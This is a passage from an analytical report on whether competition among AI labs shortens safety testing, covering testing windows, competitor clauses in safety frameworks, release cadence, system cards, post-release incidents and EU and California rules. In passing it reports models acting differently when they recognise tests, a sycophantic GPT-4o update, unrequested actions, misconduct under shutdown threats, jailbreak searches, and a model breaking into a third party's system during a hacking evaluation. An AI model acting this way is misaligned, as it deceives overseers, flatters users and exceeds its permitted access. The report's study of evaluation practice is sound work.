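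The published testing windows are a biased sample, because many companies and evaluators don't disclose dates. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards, but gives no testing period, so it can't go in the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also points out that longer evaluations take up more of a lab's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule. A close rival makes a delayed release more damaging to the lab, but doesn't change how much staff time the evaluation takes.

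### Rules that depend on a rival

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. Several frameworks let the company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones.

OpenAI added such a clause on April 15, 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The company promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

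Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, found 13 published frameworks, at least six of which referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors:

| Company | How competitors enter the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, if another developer passes or is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
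| OpenAI | No clause in 2023. Added in April 2025 with the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | In February 2025, adoption of its protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Removed in September 2025, but security levels may still depend on similar public models |
| Meta | Thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Microsoft | Compares its models with other available tools, including open-weights models |
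| Amazon | Compares its models with public research and existing tools, possibly including rival models |

The table covers Anthropic's policy only up to the May 2025 version. Anthropic revised the policy again in February 2026, so the table may not describe how the policy now treats rivals.

These clauses are better evidence than anonymous quotes that labs consider each other's behaviour when they set safeguards. But a rival's lack of caution triggers them, and its closeness matters only indirectly. Suppose lab A has a model above a danger threshold and lab B is two years behind. A can't use OpenAI's kind of clause, because B's models haven't reached the threshold. If B catches up, A may loosen its rules only if B's safeguards are weaker. The clauses also concern safeguards, so they wouldn't explain why outside testers get fewer days.

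Anthropic and OpenAI justify the clauses by arguing that strict safeguards at one company do little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. None of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason, though Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about it too. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company could apply such a clause reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them, and judging a rival's model from outside is harder still. Even if a company judges correctly, loosening its safeguards may add to the total risk, because some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model.

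One careless release could also let several companies loosen their rules at once, much as players in the laboratory race often answered a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. But those players actually made unsafe moves, whereas a clause only permits a company to loosen its rules, and companies often write exceptions they never use. OpenAI's promise of a public announcement would let researchers date any official use of its clause. If OpenAI quietly loosened a safeguard without invoking the clause, though, researchers might find no record of the change.

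A rival can also push a lab towards more caution. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12, 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them much weaker than the promise. In December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Anthropic's example seems to have led OpenAI to make the promise, but so far not to give full access.

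### The untraced 40–60% figure

Longterm Wiki's *Racing Dynamics* includes an estimate that competitive pressure has shortened safety evaluations at major labs by 40–60% since 2023, which it attributes to the research organisation RAND. It gives no title, date or method for the RAND analysis, and the citation does not lead to an original.

The page's other figures don't match the estimate. Its summary describes a cut from 12 weeks to 4–6 weeks, or 50–67%, while its table lists cuts of 68–80%. The table's only stated source is an analysis of unnamed "public safety reports". Without the original, nobody can check whether RAND made the estimate, or how it would have separated competition's effect from that of automation or smaller releases, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence.

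## Release histories: more frequent and smaller releases

The average testing window can shrink even if labs test every kind of model as thoroughly as before, because they now release more models and many of these are small updates.

Making a clearly better model used to require a new pretraining run, in which a model learns from a vast body of text over weeks or months. Much recent progress comes from post-training, a shorter stage that follows and teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, has been especially important. A lab can do more post-training on a model it already has. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models "more frequently and sometimes without major new training runs". It had therefore built automated tests that could keep up,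 and experts still did "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things.

A small update may well need less testing. If last month's model couldn't help anyone make a pathogen, and this month's has the same underlying knowledge and is slightly better at coding, most of last month's test results still apply. But an update can greatly change what a model can do even without a new pretraining run, since reasoning training can add dangerous skills such as finding software flaws.

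### How often the labs release models

The table counts the days on which each lab released at least one new general-purpose or coding model. It excludes later builds of the same model, as well as image, voice, open-weights and other specialised models.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to November 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 (median gap 125 days) | 4 (75) | 12 (28) | 10 (28) |
| Anthropic | 4 (104) | 4 (102) | 6 (65) | 13 (21) |
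| Google | 1 | 5 (106) | 6 (48) | 10 (26) |

The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, which leaves out previews such as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's count is slightly low. Google's dated release notes for developers start in December 2023, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* has copies of the latest ones. For Anthropic, systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* covers releases up to June 2026, and Anthropic's *Release notes* date Claude Opus 5 to July 24.

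The release dates of three of Anthropic's autumn models are inferred from their earliest possible retirement dates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists these dates for each model, and they fall one year after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* confirms the one-year gap for one model, which came out on June 9, 2026 and won't retire before June 9, 2027. The same gap implies that new Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models came out on September 22, September 28 and October 7, 2026, respectively.

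The three labs together had 13 release days in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 33 in less than eleven months of 2026. OpenAI sped up in 2025 and then levelled off, while Anthropic and Google sped up most in 2026. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace. But SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which excludes minor version updates, found in June that OpenAI was still accelerating. By its count, Anthropic had made six major releases in the previous four quarters, OpenAI five and Google four. Whether OpenAI sped up in 2026 therefore depends on which releases are counted.

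Cheap, minor models don't account for the whole increase. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted only flagship releases from seven labs and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Keenable's automatically generated tally, *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), also covers models that took the outright lead on a benchmark index. The average gap between the latest few leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

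Releases have clearly become more frequent, but it is less clear that the typical release has become smaller. If capability also grows faster, a lab can release more often without making each release a smaller step.

Google's releases in autumn 2026 varied a lot in how much they improved on earlier models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) calls Neon the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to all developers on October 13, Carbon on November 10, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18. Those dates span only about five weeks, so the seven-week count probably starts with an earlier, limited release of Argon. Argon scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, and by mid-November Carbon had 60 and Neon 61. Carbon was a large step, but *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu,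 2026) presents Neon mainly as a cheaper way to get frontier-level performance.

The EU Code's 20 business days of testing amount to 28 calendar days, which is longer than the median gap between Anthropic's releases in 2026. If Anthropic allowed that much testing time for every model, evaluators would often be testing two models at once.

### How the average can fall without a cut

Suppose a lab releases two new generations in one year and tests each for 120 days. The next year it does the same, but it also releases eight updates and tests each for 10 days.

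| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 2 | 10 |
| Testing of each new generation | 120 days | 120 days |
| Testing of each update | – | 10 days |
| Total testing | 240 days | 320 days |
| Mean per release | 120 days | 32 days |
| Median per release | 120 days | 10 days |

The mean falls by 73% although the lab did more testing in total and tested new generations for just as long. If $w$ is the share of releases that are new generations, and the lab tests these for $T_g$ days and updates for $T_u$ days, the mean is

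$$\bar T = wT_g + (1-w)T_u.$$

Here only $w$ changed, from 1 to 0.2. A less careful lab could release two new generations in year two and test each for only 32 days, for a total of 64 days instead of 320. A chart of average testing windows would look identical for both labs.

More updates can still do harm if evaluators are scarce. If the lab's testers can do only 240 days of testing a year and eight updates take up 80 of those days, each of the year's two new generations gets 80 days of testing instead of 120.

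### Comparing releases of similar size

A researcher can remove the effect of the release mix by comparing releases that improved a model by similar amounts. An independent capability index is a better measure of improvement than the lab's version numbers. The researcher can group releases into bands, such as those that gained 8 to 12 points, or divide the days of testing by the points gained.

If a new generation in the example adds 12 points and each update adds 1, the lab does 10 days of testing per point in both years. If each update adds 4 points instead, the lab does only 5.7 days per point in year two. The same release calendar can therefore reflect either unchanged care or much less care, depending on how much the updates improve the model.

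Testing time per point is a poor measure for single releases that change very little. Ten days for a 1-point update would look five times as careful as 20 days for a 10-point one, even though some tests take the same time regardless of the improvement. The ratio is also meaningless if a model gets worse. Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on some tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025), and a June update fixed this. Grouping releases into bands avoids both problems. A general index may also miss a jump in hacking or biology skills, so the researcher should match releases on those too.

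Few releases have both a published testing window and a usable measure of how much the model changed. The best group I could assemble is three Claude models that the UK AI Security Institute tested, but their measure of change comes from Anthropic, not from an independent index.

 

The gains below are in percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, over Anthropic's best previous score.

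| Model | Release | Gain | Institute's time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.7 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.7 | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | −0.1 | 3 working days |

The first two models made similar gains and got similar windows, but they came out only eight weeks apart, which is too short to show much about competition. Opus 4.6 made no measurable gain and got a shorter window, as the release-size explanation predicts, but one coding test is weak evidence that the change was small. systems-analysis.ru also lists stronger cybersecurity investigation among the model's improvements, a skill safety testers would want to examine.

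GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain by a shift towards smaller releases. OpenAI promoted it as a generational leap, according to Constellation Research, yet Apollo Research reportedly had about three days to test it. But the three-day figure is weakly sourced, and we don't know whether it was a reduction, because we don't know how long Apollo had to test an earlier OpenAI model of similar importance.

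Google's Carbon and Neon would make a good comparison because the same lab released them eight days apart, and one was a large step and the other a small one. Both have independent scores, but there are no dates for when their testing began and ended.

The size of the step to Claude Fable 5 is debatable, because it depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had made generally available. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, it scored 80.0, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations two months earlier, had already scored 77.8. Fable 5 was therefore a much larger step for the public than for Anthropic's testers, who could reuse some of what they had learned from Mythos Preview but still had to test the new safeguards that made a public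 release possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic used internal evaluations, internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and outside adversarial testing, but doesn't give the length of any of these tests.

### Misleading labels and steps that add up

Labs choose their own labels, so a lab that wants to test less can call a large step an update. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new models as upgrades but reports that they solved two open problems in black hole physics. A higher version number also doesn't always mean a more capable model. OpenAI markets GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

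Several small releases can also add up to a large gain in capability. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored 53.4, 64.3 and 69.2 on SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's own tests. A lab that ran its longest tests only after a 12-point gain would not have run them for either update (10.9 and 4.9 points), even though the total gain was 15.8 points in under four months. Rules that require less work on a model similar to an earlier, safe one, such as the EU's, have the same problem. A lab can avoid it by comparing each update with the last model it tested in full.

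### Does competition set the pace?

Competition may itself be why labs release so often. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google released a series of small, fast models while its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June date. By early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta's chief AI officer was mocking the company in public. Google had moved to a monthly release schedule in July, which Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interprets as an effort to match its competitors' speed. But the pressure didn't make Google rush out the flagship, whether because Google was cautious or because the model wasn't good enough.

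The leading labs were also very close while releases sped up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists LM Arena ratings for March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. By the standard rating formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. But the fact that close competition and faster releases occurred together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

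SwiftAlerts tested a different explanation, that labs use their own AI tools to build the next model faster. It found that the release data fit this explanation, but that they fit more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often equally well. It also found that the Chinese lab DeepSeek kept to a steady quarterly pace, which suggests that competition alone isn't enough to make a lab speed up.

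If competition leads labs to split large releases into small ones, comparing releases of the same size will hide part of its effect. Suppose a close rival leads a lab to replace one generation with a 12-point capability gain, which it would have tested for 120 days, with four 3-point updates that it tests for 10 days each. Each update gets the usual testing for its size, so a comparison of same-size releases shows no change, even though the same 12 points of progress now get 40 days of testing instead of 120. A researcher could detect the drop by dividing a lab's total days of testing in a year by its total capability gain that year. In this example, the result falls from 10 days per point to 3.3.

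## Testing records: better processes or less care

A lab that once tested a model for weeks and now takes days may have become careless, or it may have become better at testing.

Suppose a lab spends 40 days building a set of hacking tests and 10 days running them on its first model. Testing the next model takes only 10 days, or 2 if the lab uses five times as many machines. The total time falls from 50 days to 2, even though both models took the same tests.

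### How a test can get shorter without getting worse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for the automated tests that OpenAI described in April 2025. Every new frontier model goes through these "scalable evaluations", which have warning levels that OpenAI sets in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. If the model stays below the warning levels, the committee can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

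Deep dives aren't part of every release. OpenAI describes them as periodic and lets the committee decide when a model needs one. The policy allows the committee to ask for them often or rarely. Frequent deep dives would keep the quick tests accurate, so OpenAI would lose little by using those tests to save time. If deep dives are rare, OpenAI has dropped the slow half of the process.

A lab can finish an automated test in fewer days by using more chips. Before the general release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). That much computing would take one chip about 80 years, 1,000 chips about a month, and 5,000 chips about six days. An outsider can therefore infer very little about how thorough the search was from the number of days it took.

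OpenAI also tests a new model by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then counting how often the new replies break OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI compared the resulting estimates with real use of GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method probably works less well for new dangers, because old conversations contain few requests that only the new model could fulfil.

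A lab can also start testing before a model is finished. Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Outside testers also used an earlier version, and the final one got only limited extra tests in these areas. Counting only from the final version would make the testing period look very short. Relying on earlier tests is safe only if the last stage of training doesn't add a dangerous skill. Google checked with general capability tests and found no material change.

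Labs also save time by reusing earlier results and existing tests. OpenAI treated most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation per answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and which was at least as capable overall. Meta tested its Muse Spark model with PropensityBench, an existing test suite from academic researchers and the company Scale AI, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. But mistakes carry over too, so if Anthropic had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, its assessment of Opus 5 could easily repeat the error.

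GPT-5.6 is also a counterexample to the idea that testing windows always shrink. Four private red-teaming firms got access on June 3, 36 days before the general release on July 9, and many of their testers already knew OpenAI's safeguards from earlier launches. That window is longer than any in the earlier table, though these firms were attacking safeguards, not measuring capabilities. OpenAI had opened a preview of the model before July 9 and kept testing during the preview, so the window is shorter if the preview counts as the release.

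### Does competition reward better tests?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models gives labs a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, or getting models to behave as intended. The main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misconduct. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says Petri gave the company its first alignment score to "hill-climb on", or improve step by step. During 2025, misalignment scores fell sharply while models became more capable, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress.

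This mechanism is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence for it. Competition got closer and scores improved over the same year, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Rinehart also notes that xAI was "a different story altogether", even though xAI ranked second on LM Arena by March 2026. A lab can evidently stay near the front without matching its rivals' progress on alignment.

Later results are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rates Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview on alignment. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though still rarely. Meta's results fit Rinehart's argument better. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives scores from a test of whether a model misbehaves in situations such as being threatened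 with shutdown. The score fell from 47.7 for Muse Spark to 1.1 for its July successor (lower is better). But once a lab trains towards a score, the score can improve faster than the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Competition probably rewards some kinds of testing much more than others. Customers notice when a coding model deletes their files and may switch to a rival, so the lab has a financial reason to fix the fault. They are much less likely to notice that a model gives slightly too much help to someone making a pathogen. Rinehart's mechanism is therefore more convincing for everyday faults than for the rare disasters that race models are about.

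### What quick tests miss

A lab can rerun an old automated test quickly, but it learns almost nothing if every recent model gets nearly everything right. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Meta lists scores of 100% for GPT-5.5, 95% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 93% for Muse Spark 1.1. Anyone relying on Cybench would think the three were about equally dangerous, but on a harder test, CyScenarioBench, they scored 26%, 17% and 0.5%. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older hacking set and none of the 13 in its newer one.

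Models also recognise tests. Apollo Research found more of this evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta's follow-up found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. Most of the affected evaluations used publicly available material, which Meta thinks may have contributed. This is a drawback of reusing tests, because a model may have seen them, or descriptions of them, in its training data. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always say when it suspects it is being tested, so reading the model's reasoning can't rule the problem out.

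More computers can't speed up some tests. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to watch people do it. Google considered early results from such a trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but the participants had used older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4's testers reportedly needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's policy treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use it.

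GPT-5.6 offers the clearest comparison between automated and human testing. The best jailbreak from a huge automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to zero. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and expects to find more. Its experts could see details of the safeguards that real attackers couldn't, which made their work easier. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported before launch. Still, the experts found weaknesses that remained despite the automated search, so automation can't yet replace them.

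### What the length of a system card shows

Some observers use the length of a lab's safety document as a caution proxy. The lengths differ enormously:

| Document | Date | Last numbered page | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 | Safety tests, plus 56 pages on general capabilities and 34 on model welfare |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 157 | Safety tests and model behaviour, plus 10 pages of appendices |
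| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80 | Mostly safety tests, with no chapter on general capabilities or welfare |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 25 | Severe risks only |

Reported totals of 319, 160, 77 and 26 pages differ slightly from these, probably because of covers and revisions.

Differences between labs on this measure largely reflect what each lab chooses to put in a single file. Anthropic looks nearly 13 times as careful as Google, but more than a quarter of Anthropic's card covers general capabilities and model welfare (whether the model has interests of its own that matter). Google puts other information in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

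Comparing documents from the same lab controls for its fixed habits, but their length can still change for reasons unrelated to caution. Meta's report shrank from 157 pages for Muse Spark to 111 for Muse Spark 1.1, an update for which Meta reused its earlier methods. Google's documents got longer. Its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, had six pages, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card's safety information "meager". Seven months later, Gemini 3 Pro got 25 pages and a separate model card. This doesn't fit the idea that closer competition steadily shortens safety documents, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the six-page card was for a model that Google hadn't finalised.

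Updates can also lower the average card length, just as they can lower the average testing window. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, GPT-6.1 Terra has an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card instead of a full card. Labs may also move detail into confidential reports to regulators.

A long report can still reach the public late. Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, according to Fortune (2026), but the 157-page report is dated April 28. The shorter report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated the day that model was released. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, either. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. Counting the tests a lab ran on the final version, and how many of them involved human experts, would be more useful than counting pages.

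### Problems found after release

Problems found after release offer a better check. Users and researchers should find more of them as testing times fall if labs are just testing less, but not if labs have become more efficient at testing.

The count needs careful interpretation, though. Suppose a model has $M$ serious faults, testing catches a share $q$ of them, and the public later finds a share $f$ of the rest. The number found after release is

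$$M(1-q)f.$$

Only $q$ measures the quality of testing, but all three can change:

| | Faults in the model | Caught in testing | Missed | Share of missed faults found later | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Same testing, more users | 20 | 80% | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Better testing, more capable model | 60 | 90% | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Worse testing, less scrutiny | 20 | 60% | 8 | 25% | 2 |

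The count rises in the third row even though testing improved, and stays flat in the last row even though testing got worse.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

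Another month of the same automated tests probably wouldn't have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI needed to run a different test or give more weight to its experts' impressions. The case is good evidence that automated tests can miss what people notice, but weak evidence that testing was too short. OpenAI's account also doesn't show that a rival's progress influenced the decision. The release came only ten days after OpenAI described its system of automated tests and deep dives, but that system covers only severe harms, not sycophancy.

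Another case shows why simply counting withdrawals would be misleading. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after release. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* attributes the suspension to a US government export-control directive. The suspension had a legal cause, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's tests missed anything.

Muse Spark 1.1 is harder to classify. On August 5, 2026, less than a month after its release, Meta disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a hacking evaluation and broken into a real third party's system. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page attributes the access to a misconfigured test environment and dates the incident to the day of the disclosure. A researcher who used that date would count it as a problem found after release, even if the break-in happened before release.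 It was also an accident during testing, so a careful lab could have more incidents of this kind than a careless one because it runs more hacking tests.

Wider use also inflates the count. A fault that affects one conversation in a million appears about once a day in a product with a million daily conversations, and about 1,000 times a day in one with a billion. The count also depends on scrutiny, which varies. Meta's disclosure came a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter about its safeguards. Anthropic then cited "increased uncertainty" after such disclosures in its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1. Labs that know about these incidents will probably look harder for their own. Some problems are never counted, because someone who gets useful help with a weapon has a strong reason not to report it.

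Only one of these three cases, the GPT-4o update, is clearly a fault that pre-release testing should have caught, and one case can't show a trend. Failure rates would be more informative than counts. OpenAI used its replayed conversations to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. If labs published such forecasts along with the rates they measured after release, researchers could check whether shorter tests had become less accurate. OpenAI couldn't fairly make this comparison for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method too much since making those forecasts.

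## Changes in law and policy, from the EU Code to US pre-release testing

Proxies for caution can also rise or fall because the rules change. Since July 2025, the EU, California and the US federal government have introduced rules or agreements that could affect how long labs test their models and what they publish about the tests.

### The EU Code can move caution proxies in both directions

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Four provisions in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* affect the usual caution proxies:

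| Provision | How a lab could look more careful | How a lab could look less careful |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 business days as an example of adequate evaluation time (Appendix 3.4) | Windows lengthen at labs that allowed less | Windows shorten at labs that allowed more |
| Outside evaluation, unless a model is "similarly safe or safer" (Appendices 3.5 and 2.2) | New generations get more outside tests | Minor updates skip outside tests |
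| Model Report due at release, or up to 15 business days later (Measure 7.7) | The lab documents its tests in more detail | The lab finishes the document after release |
| Public summary only as far as necessary (Measure 10.2) | Labs that published nothing start to publish | Detail moves from public cards to confidential reports |

The 20 days are an example, not a minimum. Evaluators, including outside ones, must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. A lab could argue that an automated test it has already run on ten models needs less than 20 days.

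The published testing windows don't yet show that this provision lengthened tests. METR had roughly four weeks, or 20 business days, with GPT-5 before its August 2025 release, and must have started at around the time the Commission published the Code. OpenAI may have been preparing to comply, or this may be a coincidence. But every window for a later model in the earlier table is two weeks or shorter. The labs may still have followed the Code. Their own teams may have had 20 days, and the evaluators in the table may not be the ones they relied on for compliance.

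The Model Report contains much more than a typical system card. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and other resources testers received. The Code lists time among the things testers need, so the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may well have better data on how much time testers get than any outside researcher.

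A lab can send this report late only if the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith and the lab immediately provides an interim report justifying the release. Fifteen business days is about the delay between Meta's launch of Muse Spark and the date on its public safety report. Meta hasn't signed the Code, and its public report is a different document, but the comparison shows that a gap of nearly three weeks can be normal under the rules.

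The Code also moves some scrutiny to after release. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. A count of testing days before release does not include this work.

Signatories to the EU Code must protect their models from theft, unless a model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it lets a lab lawfully drop protections as open-weights rivals catch up. Weaker security at labs with close open-weights rivals might therefore reflect this exemption rather than a change in the labs' attitude to risk.

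### Why small updates can't be exempt forever

The Code counts an update as similarly safe or safer only if it meets three conditions when compared with a particular earlier model, called a safe reference model. The lab must not foresee any materially different way for the update to cause harm. The update's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the lab must not know of any other difference that would make the update materially more dangerous. The comparison is separate for each risk, so an update could skip outside biology tests and still need outside hacking tests.

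Small updates can add up to a large gain, as they did from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. If a lab could compare each update with the previous one, it might never need outside tests again.

The Code prevents most of this by limiting which models can serve as references. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment, with a finding that its risks are acceptable and a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. An update that skipped outside tests hasn't completed the full assessment, so it shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next one. When a reference model loses its status, the lab has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full process. This wording suggests that a model assessed with permitted exemptions hasn't completed the process, though a lab might argue that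 it has.

Models released before the Code qualify without having passed the full assessment if the lab has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. This covers OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late 2026 the labs' flagship models were far more capable than these, so the exception is now mainly useful for small, cheap models.

The Code can also affect how often labs release updates. If a lab deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, for instance through more post-training, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. A lab could respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, or by keeping each update just small enough to avoid a new assessment. Researchers who compare releases of similar size should therefore check whether unusually many updates fall just below the threshold for one.

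### Who signed and how the EU enforces the rules

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list either.

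The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and companies that don't follow the Code must show compliance in another way. They can still sign it at any time. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company might sign to reduce its legal risk without planning to test any differently.

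For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

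The Commission has used these powers cautiously. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on August 24 with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks.

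*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also warn that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. By late 2026, then, enforcement seems to have consisted mostly of questions, and a lab that ignored the 20-day example probably had little reason to fear an immediate fine.

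### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one, they must also publish a report summarizing their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum testing time.

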